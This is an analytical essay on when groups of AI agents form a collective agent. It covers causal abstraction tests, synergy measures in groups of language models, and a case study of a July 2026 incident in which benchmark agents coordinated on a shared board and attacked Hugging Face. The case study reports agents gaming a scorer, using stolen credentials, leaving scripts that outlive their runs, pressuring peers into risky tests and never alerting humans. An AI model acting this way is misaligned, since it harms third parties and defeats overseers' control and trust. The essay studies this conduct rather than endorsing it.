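The test describes a system as a *causal game*, a type of model that Hammond and others set out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). The game's *object variables* are things that happen, such as an action or a payment. Each object variable has a *mechanism variable*, the rule that produces it. For an agent's action, the mechanism variable is the agent's policy.

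Suppose a couple choose separately between the opera and a football match. If they go to different places, both get a payoff of 0. If both go to the opera, the first person gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to the football match, these payoffs are reversed. The object variables are the two choices and the two payoffs. The mechanism variables are the payoff rules and each person's probability of choosing the opera.

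A *rationality relation* lists the policies that would be rational for someone with a given utility function, for every setting of the other rules. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use *best response*, which counts a policy as rational if no other policy would give higher expected utility while the other rules stay the same. Part of a system is an agent, for a given utility function, if its policy is on the list whatever the other rules are.

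The model's *solutions* are the settings that satisfy all its rules at once. The couple's game has three: both always choose the opera, both always choose the football, or each chooses their own favourite two-thirds of the time. Game theorists call these Nash equilibria.

### Comparing the two models

To compare a detailed model M with a simpler model M∗, we need three translations:

- an *alignment*, which matches each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed one
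- *value mappings*, written τ, which turn detailed values into simple ones, such as a thousand votes into one decision
- *intervention mappings*, written ω, which turn a change to the detailed model's rules into a change to the simple model's rules.

We can then predict the effect of a change in two ways. We can make the change in the detailed model, find its solutions and translate the results. Or we can translate the change first, make it in the simple model and find the solutions there. The simple model is an abstraction if both ways always give the same probabilities:

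P_{S(M̃; ỹ)}(τ(V)) = P_{S(M̃∗; ω(ỹ))}(V∗)

Here V and V∗ are the object variables of the two models, ỹ is the change to the detailed model's rules, and S(M̃; ỹ) is the set of solutions after that change. The condition also covers the case where the rules are unchanged. The abstraction is *strong* if every change to the simple model's rules corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The group is a collective agent if the variable that represents its decisions is an agent in the simple model.

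A tester also has to decide which real actions count as changing which rule. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) that this can become circular. If we use a model's own predictions to decide what counts as an intervention in it, any causal model that fits the undisturbed system passes the test. To avoid this, a tester should write down beforehand which rule each action changes. For instance, doubling an agent's budget could count as a change to the budget rule and nothing else.

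### The actor and the critic

The main example is an *actor-critic* program, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts each action's reward, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose a charity uses one to choose between a plain front page and a dramatic one. The plain page alarms 20% of visitors and the dramatic page alarms 70%. Calm visitors donate 10% of the time and alarmed visitors 50% of the time. The reward is 1 for a donation and 0 otherwise. In the equations that Jørgensen and colleagues use, the critic's prediction for page a is

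q(a) = r₀(1 − sₐ) + r₁sₐ

where sₐ is the chance that the page alarms a visitor, r₀ is the chance that a calm visitor donates and r₁ is the chance that an alarmed one does. This gives:

- plain page: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.18
- dramatic page: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.38

so the actor picks the dramatic page.

Neither part has the goal of maximising donations. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the page the actor picks. If we freeze the critic and swap the visitors' habits, so that calm visitors donate 50% of the time and alarmed ones 10%, the actor still picks the dramatic page. Then 22% of visitors donate, whereas 42% would have donated if shown the plain page.

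The critic's utility is minus the square of its prediction error. Even if it predicts the averages perfectly, its mean squared error is 0.15 on the plain page and 0.24 on the dramatic one. The error is larger on the dramatic page because individual donations are harder to predict when their probability is closer to a half. A critic that could choose the page to maximize its own utility would therefore pick the plain one, which raises less money.

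If the critic is working, however, the pair makes the same choices as an agent that maximises donations:

| Change | Prediction for plain page | Prediction for dramatic page | Actor picks | Donation maximiser picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.38 | Dramatic | Dramatic |
| Calm visitors donate 50% of the time, alarmed ones 10% | 0.42 | 0.22 | Plain | Plain |
| Dramatic page alarms only 10% of visitors | 0.18 | 0.14 | Plain | Plain |

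The last two columns match for any other probabilities too, because a donation maximiser would compare the same two sums. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with one agent, whose utility is the reward, is a strong abstraction of the model with an actor and a critic.

This result settles a puzzle that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised in 2019. In one seemingly reasonable diagram of an actor-critic program, the critic is the only agent. The usual method of reading incentives from such diagrams then implies that the program has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, which here would mean alarming visitors or raising donations. Kenton and colleagues replied that the method doesn't apply because the program contains two agents. They also drew a coarser diagram with one agent, which gives the intuitive answer that the program does have this incentive, but they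 didn't explain why it was legitimate to use that diagram. The abstraction proof explains this, and also shows why inspecting each part separately can miss what the whole system is working towards.

The single agent in the simple model has no critic. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes how an alignment can leave some of the detailed model's variables unmatched, and here the critic is one of them. The simple model therefore can't predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. To stop the program from alarming visitors, a person would need the detailed model to find the part to change.

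The proof also assumes that the critic is right about both pages, whereas best response requires it to be right only about the page that the actor shows. Suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.18 for the plain page but wrongly predicts 0.05 for the dramatic one. The actor never shows the dramatic page, so the critic gets no evidence of its mistake. Each part is doing as well as it can given what the other does, but the pair isn't maximising donations. For the single-agent description to hold in practice, the program has to try the page that currently looks worse often enough to learn its true value.

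### When the parts never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be collective agents in any interesting sense. The proof concerns *non-trivial* agents, whose policies change in response to at least some changes in the rules around them. According to their Proposition 16, a variable in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
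- The translation never merges different situations that the supposed agent could observe.
- Each of the parts that make up the supposed agent has an *independent mechanism*, meaning that it follows the same rule whatever happens to the other rules.

The proof compares any two settings of the rules around the supposed agent. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting has a change to the detailed system that produces it. The parts follow the same rules in both cases, so they respond to each situation in the same way. The translation keeps the situations separate, so the supposed agent's policy must also be the same in both cases.

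This rules out the heater and cooler that together keep a room between 19 and 23 °C. If someone rewires the cooler so that it warms the room, both devices keep following their old switching rules. The pair isn't a non-trivial agent, even though its normal behaviour fits a goal.

The condition about merging situations prevents false positives. Suppose a script restarts a server after every red alert and ignores amber ones, while the simple model records both as "alert". If a new fault raises the share of red alerts from 20% to 80%, the share of alerts followed by a restart rises by the same amount. In the simple model, the policy seems to have adapted to the fault, although the script has not changed.

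Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with AI debate, a safety proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot false claims. Debate may stop working if the two sides collude. Proposition 16 could rule out collusion between debaters with fixed rules, but how it applies to language models is less clear. A deployed model's weights don't change, so if we treat its whole prompt as something it observes, its rule never changes either. The proposition then rules out a non-trivial agent made of such models, but by the same standard no single model is a non-trivial agent either. If we instead treat the prompt as part of the rule, telling a model about a change can alter its rule, and the proposition no longer applies.

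### Five countries and three voting rules

Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly. To measure how closely a group matches one, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. Citizens benefit from pollution at home, up to a point, and suffer from pollution worldwide. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions, which could represent taxes or advocacy, lower citizens' values of a by up to 0.1 from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65.

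In the simple model, the countries are the agents. Each has a utility function of the same form as a citizen's, with its own numbers A, B and D. In equilibrium, a country pollutes

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

The experimenters trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country. They tested it on another 500 and compared its predictions with a baseline that always predicts the result that occurs without any intervention.

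They tried three voting rules. Under *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* voting (VCG), citizens report their utility functions, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under *median voting*, the country picks the middle one of the citizens' preferred levels. Under *random dictator*, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model | Country model compared with baseline |
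|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

Each figure is the average error added up over the five countries. For comparison, if every citizen had the middle value of each parameter, the world total without interventions would be about 8.3.

A country that uses VCG is exactly one agent in this model. Adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form, so the country maximises it just as a single agent would. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from fitting the network. Small differences between scores may therefore be due more to the fitting than to the group.

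Under median voting the match is close but probably not exact, because the deciding citizen can change. Suppose three citizens prefer levels of 3 − 0.1Q, 4 − 0.3Q and 10. When the world total Q is 2, the median is the second citizen's preference, 3.4. When Q is 8, it is the first citizen's, 2.2. The country's response to pollution elsewhere has changed from 0.3 per unit to 0.1, but the simple model gives each country only one such number. The match also varied between countries. The improvement over the baseline was 93% in the largest country, with 412 citizens, and 78% in one with 107.

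Under random dictator, a country acts in any one draw exactly like an agent with the chosen citizen's utility function, so the result doesn't mean that the countries behaved irrationally. But a country's goal can change with the next draw, and nobody can predict which citizen will be chosen. This experiment penalised the randomness itself because it scored single predictions, whereas the abstraction condition compares probabilities.

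*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) gives a general way to define an abstraction's error, as the distance between the result of translating first and the result of translating last. The two models are consistent when the error is zero. By this measure, collective agency is a matter of degree, and changing how the members' votes are combined can raise or lower it even if the members stay the same.

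### What the fitting can hide

However, the percentages in the voting experiment are weak evidence of agency. The baseline assumes that interventions have no effect, so any model that learned their effects would beat it, even one without agents. A better baseline would predict pollution directly from the citizens' preferences.

The assumption that countries are agents also barely constrains the predictions. Once D/B is fixed, any combination of pollution levels is an equilibrium for some choice of each country's A/B. For example, suppose two countries each have D/B = 0.2. A/B values of 7.6 and 3.6 explain pollution levels of 3 and 1, and swapping those values explains levels of 1 and 3. The network can use every citizen's preferences to set every country's A/B, so in principle it could reproduce almost any regular pattern.

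A stricter test would let each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. The model would then make a falsifiable prediction that a country's pollution changes linearly with the world total when preferences change only abroad. The experimenters already ran interventions of this kind, but used them to estimate D/B.

The same problem affects causal abstraction more generally. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation between them can be. In one experiment, they perfectly matched randomly initialized language models to an algorithm for a grammar task that the models couldn't do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a similar result and notes that such a match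 can still give the correct answer to every what-if question.

Jørgensen and colleagues let context determine which translations are acceptable. This doesn't undermine the actor-critic result, where the translation leaves every number unchanged. But someone who claims to have found a collective agent in a swarm should show that a simple translation, chosen in advance, predicts the effects of new interventions.

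### A shared goal is not enough

Whether a group passes can also depend on how its members reason. Suppose two copies of an agent each move half of a charity's data to either an old host or a new one. Both copies have the same utility function, which is 1 if all the data ends up on the old host, 2 if it all ends up on the new host, and 0 if it is split. A single agent in charge of both halves would choose the new host.

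If each copy chooses its best response to the other, both may choose the new host, but both may also choose the old one. When each expects the other to choose the old host, neither gains by switching alone. The two-agent model therefore has two solutions. Because the single-agent model has only one, it is not an abstraction of the two-agent model, and the pair fails the test even though the copies share a goal.

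The pair passes under *first-mover* rationality, which Jørgensen and colleagues define for comparison. Each copy chooses as if the other will see its choice and adapt to it, so both choose the new host. This requires each copy to have correct beliefs about which other parts of the system are agents and what they want. Similarly, whether copies that have all been told to protect server 12 count as one agent depends on both their goal and how they expect one another to act. Copies of an AI system may also be able to read one another's weights or take their similarity into account, but Jørgensen and colleagues leave these forms of rationality to later work.

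The causal test by Jørgensen and colleagues doesn't measure whether members benefit from being in the group. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a criterion that does. It combines the members' probabilities for different outcomes into one set of probabilities for the group. Members form a "unanimously compositional group" only if each expects to do at least as well, by its own measure, under the group's probabilities as under its own. A company that makes its staff miserable could pass the causal test and fail this one. The causal test is more useful for predicting what the company will do.

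### Systems that don't settle

The models in the causal test describe equilibria, where each agent's decision rule is already adapted to the others' rules. Agents that learn at the same time may never reach one. Two pricing agents might undercut each other until neither makes any money, then raise their prices and start again. The framework can allow for agents that are only approximately rational, but it doesn't describe how their policies change as they learn. A group could also behave like one agent during part of such a cycle and like two during the rest.

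The paper proposes applying the test to groups of language models but reports no experiment on them. A tester could give three website agents separate prompts and let them choose a host together. The tester would then change the hosts' prices and reliability, tell the agents, and check whether one utility function chosen in advance predicts their joint choices better than three separate ones. The tester would need to control what each agent learns and repeat the trial many times.

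This is much harder on an open network. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no platform operator sits between the participants, so nobody can watch all their interactions. Methods that could detect an emerging collective agent from partial records, or from data that several organisations agree to share, are still at an early stage.

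## Measuring integration in groups of language models

Another approach needs only a log of what each member of the group did. It measures how much the members' actions together help predict what happens next, beyond what each member's actions help predict alone.

Suppose two agents each report a coin toss, and we want to predict an outcome from their reports. The table shows how many bits of information the reports give about three outcomes. The *exclusive-or* of two tosses is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

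| Reports and outcome | First report alone | Second report alone | Both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the same toss, which is the outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| They report separate tosses, and the outcome is the first toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| They report separate tosses, and the outcome is their exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

In the last row, seeing one coin doesn't help predict the result, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. Seeing both is enough to know the result. *Synergy* is information like this, which several parts carry together but none carries alone. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it.

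Most outcomes involve a mixture of the three kinds. In 2010 Williams and Beer proposed separating them as follows, where I is the information that reports A and B give about an outcome Y:

- I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic
- I(A; Y) = redundant + unique to A
- I(B; Y) = redundant + unique to B

These are three equations with four unknowns, so we need a separate definition of one of the four, usually redundancy. Take an alarm that sounds only if both coins land heads. Each coin alone gives 0.31 bits about the alarm and both together give 0.81, but the amount of synergy depends on the definition:

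- If redundancy is the smaller of the two single-coin amounts, a common choice known as *minimum mutual information*, the synergy is 0.50 bits.
- If separate tosses can't have any information in common, it is 0.19 bits.
- If synergy is the most that one can reveal about the alarm without revealing anything about either coin, it is 0.31 bits, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) calculate in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*.

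Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which is best. Researchers have also proved that some of the properties they want a definition to have are incompatible.

### From coins to groups

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) apply this to a group over time in *Reconciling emergences* by looking for a feature of the whole group that predicts the future better than its parts do. For example, ten lamps might switch on and off at random every second, except that 90% of the time the number of lit lamps stays even if it was even and odd if it was odd. Knowing whether the number is even now gives 0.53 bits of information about whether it will be even a second later, while knowing the state of any one lamp gives none.

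Their practical test subtracts what the parts predict from what the whole predicts:

score = I(group now; group next) − Σ I(member now; group next)

The lamps score 0.53 − 0 = 0.53 bits. A positive score is supposed to indicate synergy, but a negative one is inconclusive because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every member that carries it. If all ten lamps always copied one another and stayed as they were, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

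The whole-minus-parts score can also be negative in real data when synergy is positive. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) measured how well pairs of premises in student essays predicted the claims they supported. The average synergy was 0.32 bits per token, but the whole-minus-parts score was −0.34.

### Ten guessers and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 instances. Each instance guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The instances didn't know the size of their group or what the others guessed. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

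Identical agents usually fail at this. If the target is 137 and all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130. If they all then guess 14, the total is 140, and the group can alternate between the two forever. To succeed, the agents have to make different guesses, for example with three guessing 13 and seven guessing 14.

Riedl randomly assigned 200 groups to each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation and personality, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to choose a guess that complements theirs.

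The first of the three main measurements, pairwise synergy, is the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide only when taken together. The second, the group score, is the formula above with the group's total error as the feature of the whole. The third, the triplet measure, is how much information three agents' guesses together provide about the group's next error.

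Riedl compared the results with logs shuffled in two ways. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any lasting roles, and reordering the rounds in short blocks breaks links across time. Riedl also used a baseline of naive agents that mechanically follow the midpoint strategy.

| Measure | Plain | Personas | Personas and considering others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
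| Group score above the shuffled baseline | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Triplet measure above the shuffled baseline | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Here p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the baseline were true. The instruction to consider others changed the groups' behavior. In groups that received it, members' guesses predicted the group's next error, and members had more distinct roles. Riedl concludes that only these groups worked as integrated, goal-directed units.

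The rest of the results fit that description less well. Groups told to consider others had the least pairwise synergy. Triplets predicted the group's error no better than the best pair within them did, and Riedl accepts that this is largely redundant alignment with the shared feedback. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better. The estimated effect of the instruction on success through synergy was small, with a confidence interval that reached zero.

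Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The last column combines the group-score tests across all of each model's groups.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, personas | Success, considering others | Combined test of group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | p = 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | p = 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | p = 0.66 |
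| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | p = 0.0002 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, mostly went back and forth between too high and too low. Its agents differed in at least 80% of groups in every condition, but their differences rarely offset each other. Gemini had the highest success rates of the four models but failed the combined test. A separate test of its typical score showed synergy in both persona conditions.

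Agents using Qwen3, which reasons before answering, instead got stuck in loops when, say, 8 had been too low and 9 too high. They often noticed that the others' guesses might have changed, but couldn't settle on an answer. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once.

### How far to trust the scores

For GPT-4.1, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the group-score test at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined result is still highly significant, which can happen if many groups show a slight effect in the same direction. This is evidence of a weak tendency across hundreds of groups, but it isn't enough to show that any particular group is integrated.

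Short games make this worse. Even if we record each guess only as high or low, two agents' current and next guesses have 16 possible combinations. With three levels, there are 81. A game of 15 rounds provides only 14 transitions from which to estimate their probabilities, and estimates of information from so little data tend to be too high. Riedl corrects for this, but the results still depend on the choice of method. With three levels, pairwise synergy exceeds the shuffled baseline in the plain and persona conditions, but not among groups told to consider others. When the baseline is naive agents instead, only the groups told to consider others exceed it (p = 0.025). Riedl reasonably prefers this second comparison because it removes what agents would do without coordinating, but the shuffled baseline supports the opposite ranking.

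The definition of redundancy causes a more basic problem. Suppose two programs on separate machines each toss a coin once and report that result every round. Their current reports carry 2 bits of information about their next reports, 1 from each program. Riedl's main analysis uses Williams and Beer's original measure of redundancy and checks it against minimum mutual information. As Liardi and colleagues explain, both compare how much information the sources carry without checking whether it is the same information. They therefore count 1 bit as redundant here, and the equations give 1 bit of synergy between programs that have never interacted. Shuffling the rounds to create a baseline also disrupts each agent's own habits, so agents that merely have steady habits may still beat that baseline.

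The group score can go wrong in a similar way. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025) studied particles that move at random and found signs of emergence in their average position even when the particles had no effect on one another. We can use its formulas to calculate the score for ten of these non-interacting particles after ten steps. The average position gives 1.73 bits about the average one step later, while the ten separate positions give a total of 0.69 bits, so the score is 1.04 bits.

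Riedl's group error is also a sum over members, so independent drift could raise Riedl's score too. Riedl removed steady trends from the data, but this doesn't remove random drift. The naive agents are a limited baseline because they all guess alike. A better baseline would be artificial groups of agents that had played in different games with the same target.

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. They say a report of synergy should state the choice of parts, outcome, time lag and redundancy measure, and include at least one alternative for each. It should also include a check that the software gives the right answer in simple cases such as the exclusive-or. They warn that the choice of group feature can produce a positive group score when the parts predict almost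 nothing.

They also rank evidence by whether it shows that researchers can detect synergy, locate it, identify its cause, control it or predict it in new cases. Riedl's experiment reaches the level of control, because randomly assigned prompts changed how the groups coordinated. Finding synergy in a log without such an intervention doesn't justify a causal claim. None of these levels of evidence tests what the system is trying to bring about.

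### Integration without a goal

Synergy shows that the parts are integrated, not that the whole has a goal. The ten lamps have plenty of synergy, but if an even number are lit and someone switches one by hand, the number becomes odd and tends to stay odd, so the system doesn't return to its earlier condition. Riedl likewise describes synergy as a structural property that also appears in very simple systems and doesn't indicate sophisticated thought.

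A group can also have a goal without synergy. Suppose ten identical copies of an agent watch a server, and each restarts it whenever it goes down. Their information is entirely redundant, so their group score will be zero or negative, even though they get the server running again every time. The score is especially likely to miss a shared goal among copies of one model, because they tend to behave alike.

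Strong influence between agents doesn't show a common goal either. Comparable measurements on other groups of models are scarce. The closest come from Goodall and colleagues, who hid one speaker's messages from a language model and measured how much worse it predicted the other speaker's next message. In synthetic conversations between a flexible and a rigid speaker, the flexible one had more influence (0.51 against 0.45). In 300 real conversations about donating to charity, the persuader's messages provided 1.70 bits of information per token about the other person's replies, against 0.05 in the other direction. The two are closely coupled even if one wants a donation and the other wants to keep the money.

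Riedl's success rates are better evidence of a goal than the synergy scores, since many groups reached whatever target they had. But each game stopped as soon as the group hit the target, so nobody saw whether the group would hold it or return to it. A tester could let the game continue and take control of one agent. If the group has reached 137 and the tester changes one guess from 14 to 20, the total becomes 143 and the others learn that it is too high. The total returns to 137 if exactly six of the other nine agents lower their guesses by one, but drops to 134 if all nine do. Returning to 137 after many different disturbances, faster than the artificial groups, would show that the group works to keep the total there.

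The tester should also change how the guesses count toward the total, for example by announcing that one agent's guess now counts double. A group aiming at the total should adjust before it gets new feedback, whereas one that only reacts to "too high" and "too low" would adjust only afterward.

Even then, the goal might belong to ten agents separately, because Riedl's prompt told each of them to help the group reach the number. The causal test for a collective agent suggests comparing their joint guesses with those of a single agent that chose all ten guesses itself. Such an agent would know every total it had tried, so it would never return to one it had found too high or too low. Groups that keep alternating between 130 and 140 fail that comparison, even though every member wants the total to be 137.

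## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as a test case

In July 2026 a much larger group of AI agents formed, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

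*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did as a group. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based the joint report on six days of work at OpenAI. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers seem to have been motivated more by learning how ExploitGym scored its tasks than by stealing solutions. About 95% of them were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI also names as the main driver of the incident. Nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

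Wijk and colleagues read some of the messages and transcripts themselves but left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that these agents often sided with the agent they were reviewing and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. This matters because coordination is the main evidence that the group was a unit.

### Where the shared aim came from

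ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks may be impossible to solve in the required way, and an agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating. Many agents were already trying to cheat before they encountered other agents. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, whose task was impossible, posted the first message on the main board, asking for ideas.

Within hours the agents could work out the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way, so they looked for a general method of fooling the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts, so they could have passed at once with the flags they had.

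Hugging Face was a means to an end for the agents, who hoped to find records of other test runs there that would reveal how the scorer worked. PHASEONE10841 was apparently the first to ask the board for access. Levine is therefore right that the goal of hacking the site came from an AI agent, but many agents already had the aim behind it, because they had similar tasks and expected the same scorer. Like the dam in the server-room example, Hugging Face was within the agents' reach but probably outside their goal boundary.

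An analysis agent classified the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Nobody checked these labels in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour.

Even if the labels are right, the agents may not have had a common goal. If each wanted *its own* task to pass, their goals differed, just as the goals of two copies told to protect "my server" do. They would still cooperate to find a cheat that worked for everyone. Agents with a common goal would behave differently from agents with separate goals when one had to give up its own chance of passing to help the others.

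Some agents did take that risk. Several tried to shut down the program they were supposed to break into, to test whether a modified, easier version would replace it. Others left scripts that would send the board information about the scorer after the agents had stopped running. One of these agents wrote that it would never see the result. If it meant that, its goal extended past the end of its own run.

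However, many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts. Suppose an experiment would raise 300 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each. If the volunteer values another agent's success w times as much as its own, the experiment is worth 3w to it. An agent giving up a 90% chance of passing should then volunteer only if w is above 0.3, while for an agent giving up a 1% chance, any w above about 0.003 is enough. A sacrifice by a poisoned agent is therefore weak evidence of a goal shared with the group. The agent that first proposed the scripts deleted its own a few minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

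### What the group took to be true

An agent in List and Pettit's sense needs beliefs as well as goals. The board held findings, status reports and files that outlasted the agents that wrote them, and other agents acted on this material. The mistaken idea about the scorer shaped days of work, and agents warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. But each agent could have taken that idea from the same paper without the board.

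A better example is the agents' research into resets, in which an agent's working environment suddenly went back to an earlier state. Some agents suggested that a memory shortage caused them. Others reported resets without heavy memory use, and the theory lost support. Later, one agent built a system that automatically logged resets and reported them to the board. The agents corrected a shared view with evidence that no single agent had gathered.

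It is still hard to say what the group as a whole believed. The agents had no agreed way to settle disagreements, and confident predictions about the next reset appeared alongside messages refuting them. Each agent also read only part of the board, whose list of top-level entries alone took up 14 megabytes by the evening of 9 July. A tester could ask many agents the same factual question at once and see whether they relied on the board's latest findings, even where their own experience contradicted them.

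### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 opened the board, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

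Some agents were assigned to recruit others. They looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that might end their own chances. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such a test, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it to "please honor commit", and it apparently went ahead. Many agents needed no persuading and joined whichever line of work was busy.

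The agents also developed signals for managing shared resources, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and named an "owner" for some of the resources. In one team, agent B looked after a file that the others needed. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. Agent D weighed breaking the rule that only B could write the file against leaving the file missing. It found a precedent, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and paused its own writes.

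At other times the signals failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD.

This division of labour let the agents learn things that a lone agent could not, such as what the scorer did after an agent submitted and stopped. But a supply chain also produces things that none of its firms could make alone, yet we can explain it without ascribing a goal to the whole chain. Wijk and colleagues traced assignments but did not measure synergy, and they could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

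### Changes of plan, and agents that stayed out

Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Then one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack.

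A single agent would also switch to a more promising route, but hundreds of instances of the same model had received the same news, and each could have made the same decision separately. To learn more, a tester would have to change one thing at a time, as the causal test for a collective agent requires. For example, the tester could tell the agents that the scorer never reads transcripts. Agents that wanted only to pass should then submit their flags and stop hacking.

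About 500 agents used the board but never took part in the attack. Many of them had probably stopped running before it began. Only a few of the agents that knew about it are known to have held back on ethical grounds:

- One called the activity malicious and kept away from it.
- One continued to use stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.
- One asked the board for permission before e-mailing the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the e-mail as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

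No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it, and some agents took their concerns to the board instead. These transcripts come only from agents that used the board, so we can't infer from them whether the many thousands that never found it would have behaved the same way.

### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them ended their runs. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped.

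Activity fell sharply, but some of the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th. A new coordinator became prominent that day. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. By the end of the day 19 agents had posted signing keys, and a later wave of agents also signed their messages.

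Projects could also survive a change in who worked on them. The first attempts to record the scorer's activity petered out on 9 July. PHASEONE10841's successor then gave the project to new owners, who recruited more volunteers. On 11 July, one of those volunteers captured the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

The survival of the aim is weaker evidence, because an agent whose own task was impossible had a reason to look for a cheat whether or not any group existed. The drop in activity is also ambiguous, because the coordinators disappeared together with many ordinary agents, and the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer.

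### Three readings

The agents may have been a few leaders with many followers, many similar agents sharing a channel, or one collective agent.

The evidence for leaders is the weakest. The successor was not a main coordinator of the attack, and its share of assignments had fallen to about 5% by 11 July. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) also rejects the idea of a single leader, arguing that the network produced coordinators as it needed them and that others took over their work when they disappeared.

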